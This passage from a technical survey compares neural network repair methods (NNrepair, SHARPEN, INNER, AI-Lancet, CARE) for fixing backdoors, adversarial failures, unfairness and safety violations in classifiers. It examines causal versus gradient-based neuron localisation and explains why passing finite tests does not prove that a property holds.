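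Usman and colleagues say that NNrepair gives no formal guarantees, and they evaluate it by test accuracy. It is therefore a heuristic method, even though one of its steps uses a solver. Later papers classify it inconsistently. Ma and colleagues list it as not provable and unable to repair regions, while *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* groups it with methods that use constraint solving for stronger guarantees.

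In their introduction, Ma and colleagues cite NNrepair as an example of localisation by gradients and Arachne as an example of localisation by activation values, which does not match the original papers. NNrepair compares on/off states and multiplies activations by weights, without computing a gradient. Arachne, by Sohn and colleagues, ranks weights by the gradient of the loss as well as by forward impact, which does use activations.

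### How well NNrepair works

The largest improvement came on a digit classifier with a backdoor. A white square in the corner made the network classify any digit as a 7, and it classified only 10.38% of the test images with the square correctly. Output-layer repair raised this to 55.94%, so the network still misclassified about 44% of these images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 98.63% to 95.52%.

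This gain depended on how Usman and colleagues combined the experts. Confidence and Merged both reached 55.94% accuracy, while Naive and Voting left it at about 10.4%. The expert for 7 probably kept classifying the images with the square as 7, which conflicted with whichever expert was right. Naive then returned the original network's answer, and under Voting most of the other experts probably still voted for 7. Usman and colleagues also tested a filter that keeps an expert only if it beats the original network on a combined measure of precision and recall. For this task the filter removed every expert, which would have eliminated the paper's best result.

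On a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, the best gain was only 3.77 points, from 15.89% to 19.66%. Output-layer repair raised a digit classifier's accuracy on adversarially perturbed images from 28.37% to 38.77%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 3.14 points. The paper's summary gives 0.34 points as the best adversarial gain on CIFAR-10, but its appendix lists gains of up to 1.80 points.

NNrepair hardly improves ordinary accuracy. The largest gain was 0.20 points, from 96.34% to 96.54%, on the weaker of two digit classifiers. The stronger one gained 0.02 points and the CIFAR-10 network 0.16. These figures are optimistic because Usman and colleagues report the combination that did best on the test set, though they advise users to choose one on separate validation data. They saw no sign that network size affected the gains in ordinary accuracy, but the two backdoor results differ widely.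 Across the methods that You and colleagues compared, repair became less effective as models grew more complex.

The better layer to repair varied from case to case. Repairing the output layer gave much larger gains on the two backdoors, while repairing the hidden layer did better on the ordinary accuracy of the digit classifiers and usually disturbed ordinary images less. Running ten hidden-layer experts also made the network almost eight times slower, compared with about 4% slower for output-layer experts. Merging avoids this slowdown. Z3 found each expert's weights within a minute, but generating the constraints took 15 to 60 minutes per expert.

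### SHARPEN: measuring each neuron's contribution

An on/off comparison ignores how strongly a neuron responds and how much that response affects the output. SHARPEN, the method presented in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, tries to measure both with Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they are used to divide a joint payoff among players. Each player's share is the average of what it adds over every order in which the players could join. Suppose neuron A alone raises a score by 2, neuron B alone by 1, and both together by 5. A adds 2 if it joins first and 4 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 3, and the same calculation gives B a value of 2.

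Computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, so SHARPEN uses an approximation called Deep SHAP. Deep SHAP compares the activations for an input with reference activations from a set of background inputs, then works backwards from the output in a single pass to estimate how much each difference contributed. This can reveal a neuron that gradient-based methods would miss. In the one-input network from earlier sections, the neuron max(0, x − 1) is off at x = 0.75, where its weighted sum is −0.25. At a reference input of x = 1.5, the sum is 0.5 and the neuron is on. The sum therefore changes by 0.75 and the neuron's output by 0.5. Deep SHAP can use the ratio of the output change to the sum change, which is two thirds, where the gradient would be zero.

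In its backdoor study, SHARPEN runs this analysis on the faulty network and on a clean copy from before the attack. The score of a layer l with M activations is the average difference between the two sets of contributions:

C(l) = (1/M) Σₖ |S_faulty(k) − S_clean(k)|

SHARPEN selects the layers with the highest scores, then ranks the neurons within them by their individual differences. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, it traces a suspicious activation back to the filter that produced it. In the image classifier VGG16, the two fully connected layers nearest the output scored highest for one backdoor. The repair targeted both of them, along with two convolutional layers.

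SHARPEN's localisation algorithm requires both the backdoored network and a clean copy from before the attack, although the paper describes the method more generally as a comparison between violating and harmless inputs. This requirement limits what the backdoor results can show. A company that receives a backdoored network from a supplier will usually not have a clean copy, and if it did, it could use that copy instead of repairing the network.

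SHARPEN adjusts the selected neurons with CMA-ES, a search algorithm that needs no gradients. CMA-ES draws a group of candidate changes from a normal distribution, ranks them, and moves the distribution towards the better ones. It also learns which weights work well when changed together, so later candidates tend to change them together. Candidates rank higher if they reduce the violation, preserve accuracy on clean inputs, bring the activations on violating inputs closer to those on harmless ones, and keep the weight changes small.

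The study tested three kinds of trigger: a block of pixels, a faint watermark and a slight warping of the whole image. It measured the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the attacker's label. On a CIFAR-10 network, SHARPEN reduced this rate by 98.73% on average, and accuracy fell by 0.95%. On a traffic-sign network, the rate fell by 99.97% and accuracy rose by 4.67%. These are relative changes. A triggered image that no longer gets the attacker's label may still be misclassified.

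VGG16 was harder to repair. Removing the pixel-block backdoor reduced its accuracy by 11.30%, far more than the typical loss of under 2% that the paper emphasises. For the watermark backdoor, the attack success rate fell by 86.94% from 99.82%, so the attack still worked on about 13% of triggered images. SHARPEN was fast, however, taking 80 seconds on average. On VGG16 it took about three minutes, while CARE, a method based on causal effects, took over 11 hours.

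SHARPEN also reduced the success rate of adversarial attacks by 95.00% on the CIFAR-10 network and by 99.80% on the traffic-sign network, with accuracy losses below 1%. The repair set and the test set came from the same collection of successful adversarial examples. The result shows that the repair generalises to other examples from that collection, but an attacker could still look for new ones against the repaired network. In tests on income and credit data, SHARPEN reduced the measure of unfairness by 78.05% on average and accuracy by 1.84%.

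The choice of neurons made a large difference. On the CIFAR-10 network with the pixel-block trigger, repairing the top-ranked neurons reduced the attack success rate by 99.12%, compared with 0.51% for randomly chosen neurons and 0.05% for the lowest-ranked ones. The contrast was smaller for racial bias in the income data, where repairing top-ranked neurons reduced unfairness by 90.80% and random ones by 36.36%, so part of that improvement did not depend on finding particular neurons. On the fairness tasks, replacing CMA-ES with another search algorithm reduced unfairness by 87.40% and accuracy by 3.02%, both larger reductions than with CMA-ES.

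### INNER and AI-Lancet

Two older methods also use a network's internals to locate the source of an error. In *Interpretability Based Neural Network Repair*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) were concerned that repair can leave a network with uneven accuracy across classes or make it easier to attack. Their method, INNER, uses model probes, an interpretability technique, to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the unwanted behaviour, then optimises the neurons it has identified. Chen and colleagues report that other repair methods also improved when they used INNER's choice of neurons, which suggests that its localisation is useful even without its own optimiser.

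In SHARPEN's backdoor tests, INNER reduced the attack success rate by 75% to 99%. One of INNER's accuracy figures must be wrong, because the table lists a rise of 19.86% for a network that started at 86.89%, which would take it above 100%. SHARPEN reports a lead over INNER of 10.56 points on a score combining attack reduction and accuracy, but this lead comes from an average that includes the incorrect figure. The error favours INNER, so correcting it would widen the lead.

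*A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes AI-Lancet, a repair method by Zhao and colleagues. AI-Lancet finds the area of a misclassified image that matters most to the wrong answer and removes it to create a second image. It then compares the network's internal features for the two images to isolate the features behind the error. To find the responsible neurons, it calculates how much each neuron contributes to those features and disables neurons step by step, a process called progressive ablation. It either reverses the sign of these neurons' values, which requires no training data, or fine-tunes the neurons on extra samples.

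Reversing signs can do a lot of damage. In SHARPEN's tests on the CIFAR-10 network, AI-Lancet removed the pixel-block backdoor completely but reduced accuracy by 71.64%. Results were mixed for triggers that cover the whole image, which seem a poor fit for a method that begins by cutting out an area. With the warping trigger, AI-Lancet increased the attack success rate on the traffic-sign network by 16.31%, but on the CIFAR-10 network it reduced the rate by 92.38% and slightly improved accuracy.

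## Repair based on causal effects

A neuron can behave differently on failing inputs without contributing to the failure. In a backdoored network, one neuron may respond to the trigger and push the output towards the attacker's label, while another responds to the trigger but hardly affects the output. Comparing activations flags both. Causal methods try to tell them apart by changing one neuron's activation, running the rest of the network and measuring how the output changes. *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* introduced CARE, which ranks neurons in this way and then searches for new weights.

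### The network as a causal model

CARE treats the network as a structural causal model. Such a model has variables, a function that computes each variable from its direct causes, and outside variables whose causes it does not include. In a layered network, each neuron is a variable, its function combines the activations of the previous layer, and the outside variables determine the inputs.

The do-operator, written do(x = β), replaces the function for x with the constant β and leaves all other functions unchanged. This differs from selecting the cases where x happened to equal β. Suppose doctors rarely give a medicine to patients over 70, who also recover more slowly. Patients who took the medicine will then recover faster on average, even if it does nothing. Here do(medicine = 1) means giving the medicine regardless of age, which removes this distortion. Medical researchers often must estimate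 such an effect from incomplete data, but anyone with access to a network can set a neuron to a constant value and run the remaining layers.

CARE scores a hidden neuron x by

E[y | do(x = β)]

where y measures misbehaviour. It samples inputs, holds the neuron at β for all of them and averages y. The causal model comes from Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, who measured the effects of input neurons and subtracted a baseline, the average result over the neuron's whole range of values. CARE subtracts nothing. Subtracting the unmodified network's misbehaviour would not change the ranking, because that number is the same for every neuron.

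The ranking can depend on β, and the paper does not explain how CARE chooses it. If a neuron drives the misbehaviour, setting it to a high value raises y and gives the neuron a high score, while setting it to zero removes its contribution and gives it a low score.

The definition of y depends on the task:

- For fairness, it is the difference between the network's scores for the favourable outcome on two people who differ only in a protected feature, such as gender.
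- For backdoors, it is the score for the attacker's label, on inputs with or without the trigger.
- For safety, it is the score for the desirable output. This seems the wrong way round, but in ACAS Xu the lowest score wins, so a high score for the desirable advisory does count against it.

### From scores to new weights

CARE ranks all hidden neurons, keeps the top 10% and adjusts their weights with a particle swarm, as the first version of Arachne does, but its 20 particles start from the network's current weights. The swarm looks for the lowest value of

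fitness = (1 − α) × misbehaviour + α × (1 − accuracy)

Misbehaviour here is measured on a sample, as the share of matched pairs whose members receive different predictions, the attack success rate or the violation rate. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to accuracy.

The paper's running example is a network with five hidden layers that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The requirement is that the probability of a favourable prediction differ by no more than 1 percentage point between women and men, but the original gap is 1.30 points. CARE scored the neurons in two minutes, using about 12,400 samples. A few neurons stood out, including the eleventh in the third hidden layer, and CARE selected 13 for repair.

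With α at 0.8, the swarm accepts a two-point drop in accuracy only if the share of pairs treated differently falls by more than eight points. It stopped in round 17, after ten rounds without improvement. By then the gap had narrowed to 0.7 points, and accuracy had dropped from 0.88 to 0.86.

The scoring and the search both test individual fairness by comparing matched pairs, but the requirement concerns fairness between two groups. Improving individual fairness does not guarantee an improvement in group fairness.

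### Results on fairness, backdoors and safety

CARE narrowed the gap in all six fairness tasks, by 61.9% on average:

| Data and protected feature | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, race | 4.31 | 1.19 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Census, age | 3.31 | 2.30 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Census, gender | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Credit, age | 6.59 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
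| Credit, gender | 5.24 | 3.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bank marketing, age | 5.44 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The paper counts all six as successful repairs, but three end above its own limit of 1 point. An earlier method, which models the network as a Markov chain to find sensitive neurons, achieved an average improvement of 45.1% and lost slightly more accuracy.

For backdoors, the paper reports that CARE reduced the attack success rate from over 98% to under 1% on classifiers of traffic signs, digits and clothing, with little or no loss of accuracy. The trigger was a small white square, but the experiment assumed the operator did not know this and had to reconstruct the trigger from the network. The success rates were measured with the reconstructed trigger, so they do not show how often the original square still worked. In a separate comparison on two of NNrepair's test networks, CARE reduced the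 success rate by 99.9% and NNrepair by 19.3%.

To test safety repair, the paper used three ACAS Xu networks, each of which violated a different property, and sampled 10,000 counterexamples per network. After repair, the first network still violated its property on 65 of these inputs, the second on none and the third on one. None of the repaired networks violated its property on another 10,000 inputs that the original had handled correctly. CARE accepts a violation rate below a threshold, so all three count as repaired, although the first and third still violate their properties and the second may do so on untested inputs.

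Later tests on larger networks gave mixed results. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, CARE reduced the success of three backdoors in a CIFAR-10 network by about 98% each, although one of these repairs lowered accuracy by 13.42%. On VGG16, it reduced the success of each of the three backdoors by no more than 2%, and just scoring the neurons took about nine and a half hours. It is unclear from the comparison whether CARE chose the wrong neurons or the swarm failed to find good weights for the right ones.

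### Are gradients only correlations?

CARE's scores take far more computation than gradients, which a single backward pass produces for every neuron. The paper justifies the extra computation by arguing that gradient-based localisation relies on statistical correlation, whereas repair requires identifying the neurons that cause the defect.

That description of gradients is wrong for a network whose functions are all known. A correlation comes from recording neurons without interfering with them. A gradient comes from the network's own functions, and gives the response of the output if one neuron's value moved slightly. For a neuron whose current value is u,

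∂y/∂x = limit, as ε → 0, of (y after do(x = u + ε) − y) / ε

The gradient is therefore the effect of a very small intervention, divided by the size of that intervention. Chattopadhyay and colleagues make the same point about input neurons, although they also criticise gradients. They object, among other things, that a gradient is zero in flat regions and that it depends on the values of the other inputs. For the function x₁x₂ at the point (5, 1000), the gradient is 1000 for x₁ and only 5 for x₂, although they regard x₂ as contributing more to the result. These are good reasons not to rely on a tiny change at a single point, but the gradient still measures a causal effect rather than a correlation.

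The size of the change matters a lot. Suppose misbehaviour is y = max(0, x − 1), and neuron x equals 0.5 on half of the inputs and 1.5 on the other half. Average misbehaviour is then 0.25, and the gradient of y with respect to x is 0 on the first half and 1 on the second.

Fixing x at 2 raises average misbehaviour by 0.75, to 1. Multiplying each gradient by the corresponding change in x predicts an increase of only 0.25, because it misses the entire effect on the first half. Fixing x at 0 lowers average misbehaviour by 0.25, but the gradients predict a fall of 0.75. In a ReLU network, such predictions are exact as long as the change switches no later neuron on or off, but they can be wrong if it does.

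Researchers who study language models have examined this gap closely. They call the exact measurement activation patching: they replace a component's activation with the one it has on a contrasting input and rerun the rest of the model. Attribution patching estimates the same effect by multiplying the gradient by the change in activation. For networks with smooth activation functions, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

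error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where δ is the change in activation and H describes how the gradient itself changes. Doubling δ roughly quadruples the first term. Most of the error comes from the later layers. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Inspecting a neuron by itself therefore says little about whether its gradient is reliable.

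Flat regions are one reason gradients miss important components. Another, which Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identify in *AtP\**, is that a component's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers can nearly cancel. A small error in estimating either effect can then make the total look far smaller than it is.

Gradient estimates of causal effects can differ greatly from the measured effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the two for connections in a language model and found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and were about twice as large.

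CARE also averages over many inputs, but gradients can be averaged too. Averaging can make a neuron appear to have no effect if it increases misbehaviour on some inputs and reduces it on others, so Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging.

CARE's experiments support large interventions in practice. *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* ran the same search on neurons chosen by causal score, by gradient and at random. Averaged over the three backdoors, the reductions were 99.5% with causal selection, 27% with gradient selection and 6% with random selection. Causal selection also removed over 99% of the violations on each of the three ACAS Xu networks. Gradient selection removed 92.5% on one network, 14.5% on another and almost none on the third. The paper's text puts the 14.5% result above 90%, which contradicts its table. According to a footnote, the figures for this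 network changed after a bug fix, so the text may describe the old ones.

Repairing gradient-selected or random neurons improved fairness by about 74% on average, compared with 62% for CARE's causal selection. However, it reduced accuracy by about 18 and 12 points respectively, compared with less than two for CARE. All versions used values of α that had been chosen using CARE's results. For the credit network this value was small, so the search gave little weight to accuracy. The comparison therefore favours CARE somewhat, though this is unlikely to explain the whole difference on backdoors.

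Ranking components by gradients first and measuring only some of the effects exactly takes less computation. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measure a small sample of components, calculate the median error of the gradient estimates and add it to the estimates they have not checked. They use the remaining computation to measure the components with the largest estimates. On a language model with 9 billion parameters, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with measuring only the components with the largest estimates, in the same running time. A similar method might shorten CARE's nine and a half hours on VGG16, but more accurate scores would not necessarily lead to better repairs.

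### When neurons act together

CARE measures the effect of each neuron separately but then changes many neurons at once, 13 of them in the census network. The effect of changing them together need not equal the sum of their separate effects.

Suppose misbehaviour is y = max(a, b), and neurons a and b both equal 1 on every failing input. Fixing either neuron alone at any value β between 0 and 1 leaves y at 1 because the other is still active, so testing them separately does not show that either matters. Fixing both at zero removes the misbehaviour. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination and argues that methods based on single interventions will systematically miss such causes. Exact Shapley values, by contrast, would give each neuron half the credit.

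Conversely, if a correct answer requires two neurons to be on and both are off, switching on either one alone may have no effect. The repair would then need to switch on both, even though neither had a measured effect on its own.

Backups of this kind exist in real networks. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines how the language model GPT-2 small decides which of two people in a sentence receives a drink. Three attention heads, components that move information between words, help produce the correct name. Disabling all three lowers the model's preference for that name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads compensate. Disabling the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

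Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if researchers only examine each component's activation, gradient and individual effect in the intact network. They instead disable the main components first and see which of the others become more important. For a randomly chosen backup head and a randomly chosen other head, this method ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But it only works if researchers already know the main components. When they started by disabling other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, the method did worse than chance.

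Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups wait in reserve. They argue that most of these components constantly oppose the main one, so that removing it merely ends the opposition. Their model for the contribution of a component r is

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

where λ is the strength of the main component's signal: 1 is normal, 0 is absent and −1 is reversed. A negative γ_r makes r a counterweight. In four language models, 68 of the 81 directions they tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

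If Ahmad and colleagues are right, many backups already have a measurable effect in the intact network. The proof by Gong and colleagues remains valid, because it only requires that perfectly dormant backups be possible. Either way, taking the top 10% can leave out neurons that a repair needs. With a high β, for instance, CARE would rank a neuron that counteracts the misbehaviour near the bottom. The line also holds only within the normal range of activations, so the effect of an extreme β may be a poor guide to the effects of smaller changes.

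CARE's search partly makes up for this weakness. The swarm changes the weights of all selected neurons together and measures the result, so it can find combinations that single interventions missed, but it cannot change a neuron that the ranking excluded. Testing every pair in advance would take a lot of computation even for the small census network, whose 139 neurons form 9,591 pairs, and it would still not cover larger groups.

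### Counterfactual repair

A counterfactual question is about one case, such as whether the network would still have failed on a given input if a certain neuron had taken a different value. CARE's score instead averages over many inputs. Answering a counterfactual question usually means first inferring the unobserved circumstances of the case, then making the change and recalculating the outcome. In an ordinary feed-forward network, the input determines every neuron's value, so the first step is trivial.

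Vares and Johnson (2025) describe two methods that use counterfactuals in *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*. One of them, CCBR by Fang Liu and colleagues, traces failures to neurons in a counterfactual causal model and adjusts those neurons with NSGA-III, a multi-objective search algorithm. CCBR can therefore search for different trade-offs between repair and accuracy, whereas CARE needs the balance set beforehand through α. According to the review, CCBR improves fairness and security, but it requires a lot of computation, sometimes reduces accuracy and may not work on larger networks.

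Py-Holmes is a debugging tool that helps engineers find the cause of a failure but leaves the repair to them. It uses gradients of the loss to create variants of a failing input, then keeps those that activate similar neurons. Even a causal method can therefore benefit from gradients. Py-Holmes was evaluated only on handwritten digits.

Vares and Johnson list heavy computation, loss of accuracy and a lack of standard benchmarks among the main obstacles to causal repair. CARE's results on VGG16 and the census data show the first two. Some of Vares and Johnson's other concerns apply less to CARE. They warn that the complexity of causal models grows exponentially, but CARE's scoring time grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, because it ignores combinations of neurons. They also say that causal relationships are hard to discover in data and that causal methods are hard to fit into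 existing architectures. CARE takes the causal graph directly from the network and changes only existing weights.

Even the published success rates are hard to compare because the field lacks common benchmarks. For example, CARE's original backdoor experiments used a reconstructed trigger, while the later comparison with SHARPEN used the attacker's actual trigger.

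## Why passing tests does not prove the property

Researchers judge Arachne, NNrepair, CARE and SHARPEN by running the repaired network on a set of inputs and counting the errors. A low count is good evidence that the repair helped, but it does not prove a property that covers every input in a region. Three problems remain, and solving one does not solve the others. The search optimises a weighted score, and the network with the best score may still get some of the specified inputs wrong. A finite sample leaves almost all of an infinite input set unchecked. A changed weight also affects inputs that nobody listed, so the patch can cause new failures.

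### The search can stop with specified inputs still wrong

A network either satisfies a property or does not, which gives a search no way to rank imperfect candidates, so heuristic methods combine several goals into one score. CARE minimises a weighted sum of misbehaviour and error rate. In its census example, α is 0.8, which gives misbehaviour a weight of 0.2 and the error rate a weight of 0.8. A candidate with no violations and 85% accuracy scores 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.120. A candidate that misbehaves on 5% of the sample but is 87% accurate scores 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.13 = 0.114. The search ranks the misbehaving candidate higher, so it can discard a network that has no violations in the sample. A smaller α makes this less likely, and *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* used values between 0.1 and 0.3 for the ACAS Xu networks.

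CARE's search can also stop before the network meets the target. The algorithm then checks the result and can report that the repair failed. By that rule, the three fairness repairs that missed the 1-point limit should have counted as failures.

SHARPEN minimises a weighted sum of its four goals, which concern the violation, accuracy, activations and the size of the change, in that order:

D(δ) = w_pro L_pro(δ)/L_pro(0) + w_acc L_acc(δ) + w_act L_act(δ)/L_act(0) + w_reg L_reg(δ)

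Here δ is the change to the network's weights. For backdoors, *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* uses a violation term that combines accuracy on clean images, with a coefficient of 40, and the attack success rate, with a coefficient of 5. The separate accuracy term has a coefficient of 20. These settings strongly favour preserving accuracy. The published algorithm runs for a fixed number of evaluations and returns the best candidate without checking that the violation is below the chosen threshold.

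In the 2019 experiments with Arachne, a run could count as a success and still leave most of the errors uncorrected. When Sohn and colleagues gave it five CIFAR-10 images with different kinds of error, 67% of the runs counted as successes, although the average run corrected fewer than one of the five images.

NNrepair's solver avoids this problem for the few inputs on its list, at least until the experts are combined.

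### A finite sample misses the inputs in between

One failing input disproves a property over a region, whereas a passing input proves it only for that input. The two-input network from NNrepair's example is small enough to work out exactly what a test would miss. Its patch changed one weight from −1.5 to −1.9, which moved the input (1.5, 2) into class 0. Suppose the operator actually needs class 0 for every input with x₁ = 2 and x₀ between 1.1 and 1.9. This requirement is an addition to the original example. On this segment, the patched network computes

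N₂ = max(0, 4.2 − 2.95x₀)  N₃ = 4 + 2x₀

y₀ − y₁ = 0.5N₃ − 4N₂

The network chooses class 0 when y₀ − y₁ is positive, which happens when x₀ is greater than 1.15625. The repaired point passes easily, but every input from 1.1 to about 1.156 fails. These inputs cover about 0.056 of the segment's length of 0.8, or 7%. Before the patch, the threshold was 1.5 and half of the segment failed. The patch removed most of the violations, but the property is still false.

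If an engineer tests 20 inputs drawn at random from the segment, the chance that all of them pass is 0.93²⁰, or about 23%. Getting that chance below 5% takes 42 samples. If the failing strip were a hundred times narrower, it would take about 4,300.

Regions with more dimensions are much harder to cover by sampling. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs. If the failures fill a box that spans a tenth of each input's range, the box takes up 0.1⁵, or one part in 100,000, of the region, and 10,000 random samples would miss it about 90% of the time. For a picture with 784 pixels, even a box that spans 90% of every pixel's range takes up about one part in 10³⁶.

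A passing test can help prove the property for nearby inputs if the engineer also knows how quickly the outputs can change. On the segment, the lead of y₀ over y₁ changes by at most 12.8 per unit of x₀. At the repaired point the lead is 3.5, so it cannot disappear within 3.5/12.8, or about 0.27, of that point. This proves the property for x₀ from about 1.23 to 1.77. However, the proof depends on the network's weights as well as the test, and it does not cover the failing strip.

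A slightly larger change would have repaired the network on the whole segment. With a weight of −1.98, the network assigns every input on the segment to class 0 and still classifies the five inputs used in the repair correctly. The constraints did not require the solver to choose this value, because they covered only those five inputs.

Some papers state this limitation. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presents PatchPro, which repairs large networks at an inner layer by approximating the set of activations that a box of inputs can produce there. The approximation is not sound, meaning it may leave out activations that some inputs in the box produce, so the paper says that this form of repair has no provable guarantee.

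### A patch can create failures where nobody tested

The failing strip on the segment was there before the repair. A patch can also break inputs that were previously correct, partly because of the double role of weights, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call coupling. In their one-input network, doubling one weight moves a border from x = 1 to x = 0.5 and changes the outputs as follows:

| Input x | Output before | Output after |
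|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Suppose the repair had to raise the output at 1.5 above zero and keep the output at −0.5 or lower for inputs from 0.5 to 1. The original network meets the second requirement. The patched network gives the right output at 1.5 and passes tests at 0.25 and 0.5, but it breaks the second requirement at every input above 0.5 and up to 1. An engineer would have had little reason to test there, because the neuron with the changed weight was off for these inputs in the original network. If the border had stayed at 1, the outputs below 1 would not have changed.

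Coupling also makes extrapolating from small edits risky. At x = 0.75, raising the weight has no effect until it passes 4/3 and the neuron switches on. In deeper networks, one weight can affect the function in every linear region, so there may be many such places to check.

The patch to the NNrepair network also moves a border. On the line x₁ = 2, neuron N₂ now switches off at x₀ = 1.42 instead of 1.82, and every input with x₀ between 1.156 and 1.5 moves into class 0. Since all the constants in this network are zero, scaling an input by a positive factor scales both outputs by the same factor and leaves the class unchanged. For positive x₁, the class therefore depends only on the ratio x₀/x₁, and the patch reassigns every input whose ratio is between about 0.578 and 0.75, including (0.6, 1), the input that the patch broke.

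This reveals a conflict that the individual tests did not. The input (1.2, 2) is exactly twice (0.6, 1), so the network gives both the same class whatever its weights, unless the repair also changes the constants. But the segment property requires class 0 for (1.2, 2), while Usman and colleagues require class 1 for (0.6, 1). Their second patch restores (0.6, 1) and therefore has to break (1.2, 2). It moves the threshold on the segment from 1.156 to 1.206 and nearly doubles the failing share, from 7% to 13%, yet the patched network passes all six listed tests.

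A repair can cause new failures even if it moves no region borders. The first version of Arachne changes only weights into the output layer, which no ReLU follows, so the borders stay where they were. But the edit still changes the output for any input that activates the neurons feeding those weights. Tokui and colleagues tested their own implementation of Arachne on 18 combinations of network, data set and training length, and accuracy on held-out images fell in 17 of them. In the worst case, Arachne corrected 19% of the images that the network had misclassified but broke 40% of those it had classified correctly, which reduced accuracy from 55.9% to 42.3%. The search's score included a sample of correctly classified images, but this did not protect the others. NeuRecover, which they designed to limit such damage, never broke more than 9.2% of the correctly classified images, but it still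 lowered accuracy in 11 of the 18 cases.

A repair method can avoid distant side effects by leaving the original weights unchanged. The method in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) adds a small patch network for the linear region that contains the faulty input. The combined network provably corrects that input and keeps the original outputs on inputs away from the repaired region.

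### What papers mean by "repaired" and "verified"

Much of the literature defines success in a way that allows for these gaps. *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* begins its definition of safety by saying that collision-avoidance systems must satisfy all safety properties strictly. It then offers an alternative, which is to keep the violation rate below a threshold. For a network N, a property ρ and a set of inputs X, the violation rate is

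VR(ρ) = P(N(x) violates ρ | x ∈ X)

The paper calls a network "violation-free" if its violation rate is below a constant ξ. If ξ is above zero, a violation-free network can still violate the property. The paper defines "backdoor-free" the same way, using the attack success rate instead.

These definitions replace "every input" with "nearly every input", and in the experiments the rate is measured on a sample. CARE's algorithm is written in terms of verifying the property, and it returns "Verified" if the original network already passes. When the property is defined by a rate, "verified" may mean only "rarely violated", which is how the ACAS Xu network could count as repaired with 65 failures remaining.

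For that network, the 0.65% rate is the share of the sampled old failures that remain, not the share of the property's whole input set on which the network fails. The second figure could be far lower if the original network failed on only a small part of the input set. But a sample of old failures cannot reveal new ones, which is why the paper needed its second sample.

SHARPEN's threshold also applies to a rate measured on a finite test set, so even a threshold of zero would require only that every attack in that set fail. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* ranks methods by the percentage reduction in violations minus the percentage loss of accuracy. The repair of the watermark backdoor on VGG16 scores 84.32, although the attack still works on about 13% of triggered images. The score is useful for comparing methods, but it does not show whether a repaired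 network satisfies the property.

### What a clean test result does establish

A test without failures still puts a limit on how common failures can be. If a network fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent random samples all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If none of the n samples fails, the engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications, and gave it for samples of more than 30.

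For 10,000 samples without a failure, the limit is 0.03%. Certification work on the ACAS X family used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none of them failed, the limit would be one in 500,000. That is strong for most purposes, but a system at that limit would still fail about 20 times in ten million encounters.

The rule holds only if the samples were not used to choose the repair. Suppose a search tries 2,000 candidate networks, as CARE's swarm of 20 particles can in 100 rounds, and each candidate fails on 5% of inputs. Each has about a 4.6% chance of passing 60 random tests. If the candidates failed on unrelated inputs, around 92 of them would pass all 60 by luck. The search would pick one of these because it passed, and the rule would then wrongly give 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 5%. The final test therefore needs fresh data. SHARPEN's backdoor study, for example,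 uses 1,000 test images for the repair and measures the attack success rate on the rest.

The samples also have to resemble the inputs the network will receive in use. In its fairness experiments, *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* drew each feature independently from a normal distribution. Features such as age and marital status are related in real people, so a low rate on the artificial sample need not mean a low rate in the population.

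### Why the limit does not cover an attacker

A low failure rate means that random guessing would take a long time to find a failure, but an attacker can search for one deliberately. On the segment in the NNrepair example, the lead of class 0 falls steadily from 3.9 at x₀ = 1.9 to −0.72 at x₀ = 1.1. An attacker who starts anywhere on the segment and keeps moving in the direction that reduces the lead will reach the failing strip, even though 20 random samples miss it almost a quarter of the time.

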